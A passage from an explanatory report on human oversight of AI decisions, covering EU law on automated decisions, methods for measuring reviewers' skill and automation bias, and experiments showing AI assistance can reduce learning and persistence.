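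A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from what the program should have calculated, even if it was accurate about the child. Many of the differences were small. Workers also had other legitimate reasons to depart from a score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

The county's working conditions differed from Cigna's in ways that probably helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information when the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention that workers had time to inspect those records and had learned the job before the program existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. The county didn't vary any of these conditions experimentally, so the study can't show which mattered.

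The approval rule made overrides harder, but only for cases labelled high-risk. This made it harder to overlook a child in danger than to order an unnecessary investigation. An employer can protect against the worse error in this way by making certain proposals harder to reject, as long as staff can still reject them when they have good reason.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. The right doesn't apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view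 and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a token reviewer could have been enough to avoid it. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank that almost always follows such a score may therefore not avoid Article 22 by having an employee give final approval.

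Regulators don't always measure what reviewers do. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next. In its *Decision notice* (2024), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. The Home Office had said that staff could accept or reject each recommendation, that it encouraged them to reject unsuitable ones and that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Staff also had to enter an accepted action in another system before it took effect.

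Those rules are sensible, but the notice gives no rejection rate or time per case, so it can't show whether staff followed them. The regulator was ruling on a request for documents, not on whether the human review was adequate. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, has since made a complaint that examines IPIC's rules on returning people to other countries and on reporting conditions for immigration bail.

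Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse what the system produces. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or limits how much work an override may involve.

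Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, migration and access to benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, organisations don't yet have to comply. Public authorities have until August 2030 for many systems that were already in use.

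In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that most of them expect people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He thinks the policies do harm as a result, because a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to use and takes the blame when it fails.

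The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan gives some support to Green's doubts about Article 14's emphasis on awareness, since their course did not fully protect them from bad advice. The Allegheny workers are evidence against the strongest version of his claim, since they noticed many scores that were too low. But they had learned to judge cases without the program, and lawmakers can't assume that future reviewers will have done the same. At Cigna, the doctors' ability hardly mattered, because 1.2 seconds is too short to apply medical knowledge.

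Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. The Dane County trial produced roughly this kind of evidence, but it began assigning cases in 2017 and its final summary did not appear until January 2024. An agency whose AI system changes every few months would need a faster test, such as deliberately placing errors in the ordinary workload.

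## How effects on skill are measured

Placing errors in a reviewer's ordinary workload can show how well she currently checks proposals. It is harder to tell whether the AI has made her better or worse at the job, because that depends on how her skill would have developed without it.

Most trials of AI assistance can't show whether using it reduces people's skill. A typical trial gives half of a group of doctors an AI's diagnoses, leaves the other half to work alone, and compares their accuracy on the same day. Doctors new to the AI have had no time to lose skill, and if all of them have used it for a year, any loss affects both halves. To detect deskilling, researchers need to test people without the AI after they have used it for some time, and compare them with similar people who never had it.

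### The four effects in symbols

Wang and Baiocchi define their four effects by whether people had the AI in the past and whether they have it now. Y(past, now) is the percentage of cases people get right, where 1 means with the AI and 0 means without it. For example, Y(1, 0) is the accuracy of people who had the AI on every earlier case but don't have it on the current one.

This example uses the same four groups of doctors as the earlier one but changes two of the numbers. Doctors who have never had the AI still get 80% right and first-time users still get 88%, but doctors who have had it for a long time now get 85% with it and 74% if the hospital has just switched it off.

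| Effect | What it compares | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Constant assistance with none | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 85 − 80 = +5 |
| Immediate (δ) | First-time assistance with none | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Constant with first-time assistance | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 85 − 88 = −3 |
| Skilling (λ) | Assistance just removed with none ever | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 74 − 80 = −6 |

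The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the score of the first-time users cancels out:

δ + Δ = [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = τ

Here, 8 − 3 = 5.

Suppose this hospital runs a same-day trial when the AI arrives and another later, and nothing else changes. The first trial finds a benefit of 88 − 80 = 8 points, and the second finds 85 − 74 = 11. The doctors have become worse both with the AI and without it, but the larger benefit makes the AI seem more useful.

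Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the difference the tool makes during testing the "tool-removal cost", and warns that it doesn't measure lost skill. In the example, the doctors score 11 points lower without the AI than with it, but only 6 points lower than colleagues who never had it.

Whether each effect is positive or negative can suggest what to do. If the AI does harm at first and the harm shrinks with use, doctors may need practice with it before they use it on patients. If it helps at first and the benefit shrinks, doctors may have started to follow it too readily or to ignore it. These two problems need opposite remedies, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has occurred. Habituation and deskilling may also be linked, since a doctor who has become worse at diagnosis will probably notice fewer of the AI's mistakes.

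All four scores must come from the same point in time. Doctors gain experience and their patients change, so a before-and-after difference may have causes other than the AI. The disputed fall in colonoscopy detection rates comes from a before-and-after comparison.

### Staggered starts and stops

To get all four scores at once, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomly assigns people to start or stop using the AI at different times. A four-week version would have eight groups:

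| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the AI | off | off | off | off |
| Starts in week 4 | off | off | off | on |
| Starts in week 3 | off | off | on | on |
| Starts in week 2 | off | on | on | on |
| Always has the AI | on | on | on | on |
| Stops in week 4 | on | on | on | off |
| Stops in week 3 | on | on | off | off |
| Stops in week 2 | on | off | off | off |

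In week 3, one group gets the AI for the first time and another loses it. Doctors due to start in week 4 still count as never assisted, and those due to stop in week 4 still count as always assisted. An ordinary stepped trial staggers only the starts, so it can't measure the skilling effect.

Each extra period adds two groups to the design, so each group has fewer people. Doctors who work together may also influence each other's opinion of the AI, in which case researchers may have to assign whole clinics to groups.

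Another limitation is that the formula for the skilling effect uses only the first period after the AI is removed. A doctor might do badly in that period because she keeps looking for a tool that is no longer there, then recover within a few days. A longer follow-up of the trial participants who stopped using the AI could show whether this happens.

### Randomising case by case

In some trials, researchers decide at random for each case whether to show the doctor the AI's recommendation. Every doctor then gets a mixture of assisted and unassisted cases, so the trial has no group of doctors who always or never had the AI.

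Suppose a doctor who has had the AI on half of her cases performs halfway between someone who always had it and someone who never did. She gets 86.5% right with the AI (halfway between 88% and 85%) and 77% right without it (halfway between 80% and 74%). The benefit measured in the trial is 9.5 points, higher than both the global effect of 5 and the immediate effect of 8. The estimate is too high mainly because the doctor has lost some of her unassisted skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

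The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi worked it out for three simple models in which unassisted skill stays the same. In one model, people follow the AI more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the estimate of the global effect is then wrong by

−(1 − p)(2a − 1)s

where *p* is the share of cases with the AI, *a* is its accuracy, and *s* is how much more often a fully habituated person agrees with it than a newcomer does. With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 points. It also understates the benefit if people learn which recommendations to trust, and overstates it if they grow tired of the AI's mistakes and ignore it.

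The Dane County trial used this kind of design, since the judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that earlier cases had affected later ones but, according to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai's team acknowledged that its test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, 52 randomised individual decisions and 189 randomised people. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the AI was removed. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, which is too few to show much about months of reviewing. The counts are approximate, because an AI research tool selected the trials and first classified them. One of the researchers then checked the results and reclassified how 36 trials had dealt with repeated exposure.

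Case-by-case trials do give less noisy estimates. In one set of simulations of growing automation bias, the stepped design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than the case-by-case design when people adapted strongly, and about 3,700 when they adapted weakly. The median trial had 89 decision-makers. A small trial that needs only the global effect may therefore do better with the simpler case-by-case design, but that design can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people adapt.

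### Tests with the AI switched off

The most direct measure of skill is a test without the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. Both groups then did the same three problems without AI, so neither had a harder test. But scores on an immediate test can also reflect temporary states, such as tiredness or annoyance at losing the chatbot.

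A delayed test gives temporary effects time to wear off. Trattner, who studies tools for checking factual claims, suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, with longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work or in education. The longer the delay, the more people drop out, and those who return may not be typical.

A transfer test uses new cases, so that people can't answer from memory. If a doctor has reviewed drafts about sick children, a near-transfer test could give her another message about a child with similar symptoms. A far-transfer test could ask her to spot what is missing from a draft about an elderly patient's medication. If she did well only on the near-transfer test, that would suggest she had learned about those symptoms but not how to check drafts in general.

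The result of any of these tests depends on the comparison group. Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people score 70% after practising with an AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no extra practice. In this example, people learn something by practising with the AI, but no more than they would by practising alone.

A trainee who scores lower after a year of reviewing AI proposals than colleagues who worked alone may have lost skill, or she may have improved more slowly than they did, which is a failure of skill formation. To show that she lost skill, researchers need her score from an earlier test of comparable difficulty.

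Tests can also change the skill they measure. A monthly test without AI is a form of practice, and might prevent some of the loss it was meant to detect. One solution is to give the monthly tests only to some people, chosen at random, then test everyone at the end and compare the two groups.

The order of test questions also matters. Trattner describes a study in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims, most of them with an AI. In a test straight afterwards, people in the two AI groups judged four claims with the AI and then four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the other. Because the unassisted claims always came last, it is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the AI and how much from fatigue or other effects of order.

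Scores earned with AI help can't replace tests taken without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that among 97 people who played a game with and without AI help, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more.

### Seeded errors and signal detection

Tests without AI don't measure how well someone judges proposals, but seeded errors can.

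Measuring one reviewer accurately takes many seeded errors. If she catches about half of them, a manager needs roughly 96 to estimate her catch rate to within 10 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. At one seeded error per hundred proposals, she would have to review 9,600 proposals. Adding errors more often would be quicker but could change her behaviour, just as the hospital radiologists missed fewer cancers when cancers were common.

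Errors planted to test reviewers need to resemble the AI's real errors, since a reviewer who catches typos may still miss an omitted diagnosis. Someone also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer misses before they do harm. No published field study appears to have planted errors among AI proposals and followed the same reviewers for months.

Signal detection theory can show whether a reviewer who catches fewer errors has become worse at recognising them or just less willing to object. As before, *c* is the share of wrong proposals she catches and *f* is the share of right ones she overturns. The two measures are

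d′ = z(c) − z(f)

B = −½ [z(c) + z(f)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.02) ≈ −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well she tells wrong proposals from right ones, and is zero if she objects equally often to both. Bias, B, measures how much evidence she needs before she objects. (Textbooks usually call it c.)

These formulas apply to both the active and the nearly passive reviewer from the earlier example of 1,000 proposals. The nearly passive reviewer overturned no good proposals, which makes z(f) infinite. Peh and colleagues describe a standard correction that adds a half to each count and one to each total.

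| | Errors caught | Good proposals overturned | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active reviewer | 25 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| Nearly passive reviewer | 5 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 2.04 | 2.26 |

By this measure, the two reviewers are equally good at telling good proposals from bad ones, but the passive one needs much more evidence to object. If they were the same person a year apart, the change would suggest routine approval or greater trust rather than a loss of skill. But this conclusion rests on very few objections. If the passive reviewer had overturned just one good proposal, d′ would have been 1.71.

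A fall in d′ doesn't prove that skill has declined either. An expert who stops reading proposals will have a d′ near zero, even if she could still judge them well.

Whether a high B is a fault depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which can be simplified to

β* = (share of right proposals ÷ share of wrong ones) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

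The reviewer should object when what she sees is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong proposal as from a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, and accepting a wrong proposal is as bad as objecting to a right one, β* is 19. If accepting a wrong proposal is 19 times as bad, β* is 1, and she should object on much weaker evidence.

These measures can reveal changes that overall accuracy hides. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no AI, some saw recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The amount of evidence needed fell further between the first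 ten puzzles and the last ten in two of the three groups with recommendations, but not in the groups without them.

This threshold is for saying yes to a theme, so it doesn't directly measure willingness to approve the AI's proposals. People who knew more about the task were just as prone to the shift, but they were members of the public, so the result may not apply to professionals.

### Advice, time and comments

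Researchers often measure how far people move towards the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is

W = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, the AI predicts 10 and she changes her estimate to 7, she has moved 3 of the 6 days towards the AI's prediction, so the weight is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the AI and 1 if she adopted its prediction. It is undefined if her first estimate matches the AI's.

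For yes-or-no decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, or how often people change their answer to match the AI's. An agreement rate is easier to collect, but *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out that people may agree with the AI because they had already reached the same answer.

None of these measures shows whether following the advice was wise. Raees and Papangelis describe two that do: how often people switch to the AI's answer when they are wrong and it is right, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets in fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in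 80% of cases where it was wrong. Counting a switch to a right answer as a hit and a switch to a wrong one as a false alarm gives a d′ of about 0.43. People mostly kept their first answer and were poor at recognising when they should change it.

How much someone relies on AI is also an ambiguous sign of their skill. A doctor has good reason to give the AI more weight if their unassisted accuracy has fallen from 80% to 74%, but also if the AI has improved. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that even studies that follow people over repeated sessions have focused on whether they rely on the AI appropriately, rather than whether they can still reason without it.

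Review time and the number of comments are easy to record, but they are only rough evidence of effort. A review can be too short for a proper examination, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials, but a long one doesn't prove that the reviewer was thinking about the case. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, but were not significantly more accurate. Comment counts are also ambiguous, because a reviewer may write fewer comments when the proposals improve.

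### What people say about their own ability

The simplest approach is to ask people whether they are losing skill. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and participants' confidence in their own abilities fell.

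| Share who said they could | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve difficult problems themselves | 90.0% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Check answers to difficult problems | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Solve complex problems themselves | 70.0% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Check answers to complex problems | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

Hümmer and colleagues interpret the decline as skill erosion, but the survey can't establish that. It had no comparison group, and its sample changed between waves, with the share of students rising from 43% to 61%. The numbers are also so small that the fall in the first row would have disappeared if four more people in the last wave had said they could solve difficult problems themselves. Even a real fall in confidence might mean that people had become more realistic about what they could do.

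The survey also included the same four maths problems each time. Overall accuracy was 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%. But participants could use ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure unassisted performance.

On the hardest problem, which involved maximising profit under constraints, the share of respondents who said they could prove their answer correct rose from 66.7% in the survey's first wave to 80.0% in its last. Over the same period, however, respondents reported less confidence in checking complex problems in general.

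In the last wave, 93.8% thought their answer to that problem was correct, but only 11 of the 23 answers were. The comparison is imperfect because the question about belief was meant for people who had used ChatGPT, and the percentage fits 15 people out of 16. Even if all 11 correct answers came from those 16, at least four of the 15 believed a wrong answer.

The survey therefore provides some evidence of overconfidence and shows what people believed about themselves. Those beliefs matter because someone who feels sure of her ability may see no reason to practise or check. But Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test people's ability to check answers, and suggest testing this with deliberately wrong AI solutions.

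People can also misjudge how well they have just performed. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had earlier received AI help rated their success in the unassisted round higher than did people who had never received it, although they did not reliably play better. Trattner recommends asking people how likely each answer is to be right and comparing this with their actual accuracy. The comparison shows how well people judge their own accuracy, though it doesn't measure skill by itself.

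### Doing the task and judging proposals

The same person can score differently on a test of doing the task and a test of judging proposals. The British screening readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its output than when they worked alone, a problem that a test without the AI would not have revealed. Conversely, a programmer who has reviewed an AI's code for two years may still spot a bug in it quickly but struggle to write the same program from scratch.

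An employer needs to know how well a reviewer can judge proposals, which she does every day, and how well she can do the task herself, which she must do if the system fails or gives a useless answer. Being able to do the task probably also helps her judge proposals, especially when the AI has left something out.

Researchers could measure the skilling and habituation effects in one session by giving people new cases, some to solve alone and some with an AI proposal that might be wrong. They would measure the skilling effect by comparing how well long-term reviewers and people who have never had the AI do on the unassisted cases. They would measure the habituation effect by comparing long-term reviewers with first-time users on the cases with proposals. No published study appears to have given both tests to the same people after months of reviewing.

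The results for right and wrong proposals should be kept separate, because a small overall change can hide a large change in one of them. In the example with the four groups of doctors, the habituation effect was −3 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctors handle its correct proposals as well as before, the share of its errors they catch has fallen by 30 percentage points.

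## How ready-made answers reduce practice and learning

A new doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses from her first day may get through more cases than a colleague who works alone, but learn less from them. The colleague has to think of the illnesses that could cause the symptoms, gets some of them wrong, and finds out how long a hard case takes. A doctor who starts with the AI's answer can miss all of that practice.

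Researchers have tested this mainly on people who asked an AI for help, which differs in some ways from reviewing proposals. But in both situations, people can see an answer before they have produced their own.

### Producing an answer and reading one

People usually remember an answer better if they produced it than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* describes a test in which some students filled in the missing letters of words such as ALC-H-L, while others read the complete words. It also cites a statistical summary of 86 studies that put the average benefit at 0.40 standard deviations. In an experiment in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, people who had produced words later recognised 85% of them, compared with 76% for people who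 had read them.

The benefit of working out an answer seems to come partly from connecting it to things one already knows. In *The effects of linguistic relationships among paired associates on verbal self-generation*, 90 people read 30 words aloud and worked out another 30 from clues. They recognised more of the words they had worked out than the words they had read if the clue was related in meaning, such as an opposite or a synonym, but not if it was a rhyme. *From Thought to Senses* cites research that found the same benefit with words and numbers but not with nonsense words.

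Effort alone doesn't explain the generation effect well. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* cites a summary of earlier studies in which harder tasks brought no greater benefit. The benefit was about twice as large when each person read some items and produced others as when one group read and another produced, perhaps because people pay less attention to items they only have to read. A doctor who works out some diagnoses and reviews the rest might likewise pay less attention to the ones they review.

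The advantage of producing an answer over reading one also grows with time, according to *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning*. A test given right after a task may therefore understate how much learning people lose by reading answers.

### Fewer mistakes to learn from

Remembering a word is much simpler than diagnosing an illness or finding a bug in a program. People also learn to diagnose and debug by making mistakes and working out what went wrong, and an AI that supplies correct answers prevents many of those mistakes.

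In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered finding bugs, reading code and the concepts behind the library, but not writing code.

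Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that people who had used the AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who hadn't. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without the AI ran out of time on the second task, compared with none of those who had it.

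The gap was largest on the questions about finding bugs, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The median programmer without the AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and the group without the AI also had many more errors involving Trio's own concepts. Shen and Tamkin think people became better at debugging by fixing these errors themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of running into fewer errors from the other effects of having an AI.

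Some people in the AI group learned much more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched their screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix their bugs | 4 | 24% | 31 |
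| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The two people in the last row worked almost exactly like those in the first, except that they then asked about the code they had accepted. They were the closest in this study to careful reviewers. Their high score is encouraging, but it comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

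Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but scored about the same on the quiz. This also fits the generation effect, since copying out an answer doesn't require a person to think of it.

### Giving up sooner

People who are used to getting answers may also become less willing to work without them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one of them, the fraction experiment mentioned earlier, people did 12 problems with or without GPT-5. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems.

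Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they could skip any problem without losing money. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence, but they also counted skipped problems as unsolved. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, leaves out the skipped problems.

| Experiment | Earlier problems | Solved without AI | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
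|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | With AI | 0.57 | 0.20 | 71% |
| | Alone | 0.74 | 0.11 | 83% |
| 2. Fractions | With AI | 0.71 | 0.10 | 79% |
| | Alone | 0.77 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 3. Reading | With AI | 0.76 | 0.08 | 83% |
| | Alone | 0.89 | 0.01 | 90% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI skipped more problems and also gave more wrong answers on those they attempted, so giving up explains only part of the difference.

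The large gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of how the researchers excluded people. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, they left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 earlier problems. But people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who had worked alone but only six of the 191 who had used the AI. The exclusions therefore probably removed many of the weakest people from the group without AI, but not from the AI group.

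The exclusions could explain the whole gap. If none of the excluded people would have solved any of the final problems, the full groups would have scored 0.54 without the AI and 0.55 with it.

The second experiment fixed this problem. All 667 participants first tried three easy fractions alone, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% of people with the AI and 12.9% of those without. The people without the AI also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, so both groups saw their screen change. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant.

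Six points is the better estimate of the effect on fractions, though it may still include some annoyance at losing the assistant.

Afterwards, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. This doesn't show that asking for hints protects people's skills, because participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start. The groups had done about equally well on the three easy fractions, but such a short test is a poor measure of how hard people will try later.

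Differences between the people in each group can matter a lot. People who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had access. Neither group had received help, so the 12-point difference probably reflects the kind of person who turns down an available AI. It is slightly larger than the 11-point difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

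The third experiment used reading questions from practice tests for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose one of four statements about how the texts were related. People who had used the AI on five of these questions solved an average of 76% of the next three without it, compared with 89% for the others. The difference in skipping was significant in this experiment, although Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The result suggests that the effect isn't specific to arithmetic.

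Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence, neither of which their experiments tested. First, people who see an AI finish a problem in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, so that ordinary work feels slow and tiring. They then have more reason to use the AI next time, which strengthens the expectation. Second, people who rarely work without AI don't find out what they can do, and may give up on problems they could have solved.

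### Copied answers in maths lessons

School pupils have more reason to learn than online volunteers who earn the same whatever they answer, because pupils will need the material again. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About 50 classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar ones.

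The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The rest had a tutoring version, which used the same model but was told to give hints without revealing the full solution. Teachers had supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The scores below are the average for pupils without AI and, for each chatbot, the score implied by its estimated effect.

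| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring version | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were working well.

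The pupils with the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with the tutoring version thought it had improved their exam results.

The plain chatbot also often gave wrong answers. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes how the researchers asked it to solve each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right only 51% of the time. Pupils seem to have copied its faulty solutions without learning them. Where its reasoning was often faulty, they scored lower on the practice problem but not detectably lower on the matching exam problem. Learning wrong methods from the chatbot therefore doesn't seem to explain their poor exam results.

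The chatbot's arithmetic mistakes support the same explanation. They reduced practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although pupils should have found them easier to spot. In the terms used for reviewers, the pupils over-relied on the AI. Practice and exam scores both counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to hand in any answer they could get.

The tutoring version may have done less harm because it gave hints, and pupils who used it did send more messages and make more attempts of their own. But it also had the correct solutions, which the plain chatbot lacked. The trial changed both features at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

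### Paying for help with logic puzzles

If people learn less because they stop thinking for themselves, making help more expensive should protect their learning. Wu, Belem and colleagues tested this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier. The 124 participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked without AI for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask AI for help, and then without AI for about eight more minutes.

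Each request for AI help revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle phase. The researchers randomly set the price of a request at 0.1 points for one group and 0.18 points for another, and a third group had no AI.

| | No AI | Help at 0.18 points | Help at 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in correctly placed objects per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
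| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

Because the prices were random, this comparison isn't distorted by weaker solvers asking for help more often. All groups tended to improve, but the group with cheap help improved least, so its members learned more slowly rather than losing skill. But the evidence is weak, because the differences in requests and in improvement passed only a lenient statistical test. The clearest result is that the group with cheap help was slower in the last phase, although it was about as accurate as the others.

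To separate skill from help, the researchers used a latent-ability model, which treats skill as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the two phases without AI. A more skilled person should place more objects correctly and take less time. If θ is skill, the model assumes that

accuracy = average accuracy + θ + noise

log of response time = average log time − θ + noise

Skill in the last phase is skill in the first phase plus a gain, *g*, which depends on how the person worked in between:

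θ(last) = θ(first) + g

g = b₀ + b₁θ(first) + b₂S + noise

*S* is the "solo share", the average fraction of the time on a puzzle that a person spent working before first asking for help. Puzzles where they never asked count as 100%. All measures are standardised, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

The estimates were b₀ = 0.67, b₁ = −0.53 and b₂ = 0.125. The expected gain is 0.67 for a person with average initial skill and an average solo share, and 0.67 + 0.125, or about 0.79, if their solo share is one standard deviation above average. The negative b₁ means people who started out weaker tended to improve more.

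When the researchers replaced the solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient on the number of requests was almost exactly zero. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose two people each spend two minutes on a puzzle and ask for help once, one after 10 seconds and the other after 100. Their solo shares are 8% and 83%, and the second person has done most of the reasoning by the time the help arrives.

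This weakly supports the idea that thinking first matters more than avoiding help. The 95% interval for b₂ ran from 0.002 to 0.246, and it included zero once the model also controlled for the price of help. For people whose data weren't used to fit the model, the solo share predicted last-phase results only slightly better than the number of requests did. People also chose when to ask, so those who waited may have been more interested in the puzzles. Any thinking people did after a hint counted as time not spent working alone.

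*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* also found that people who explained their reasoning to the AI on at least 40% of their turns later held 1.78 more discs per game when playing without AI than people who had never had AI help. No other group of AI users differed significantly from people who had never had AI help. As before, participants chose for themselves whether to explain their reasoning.

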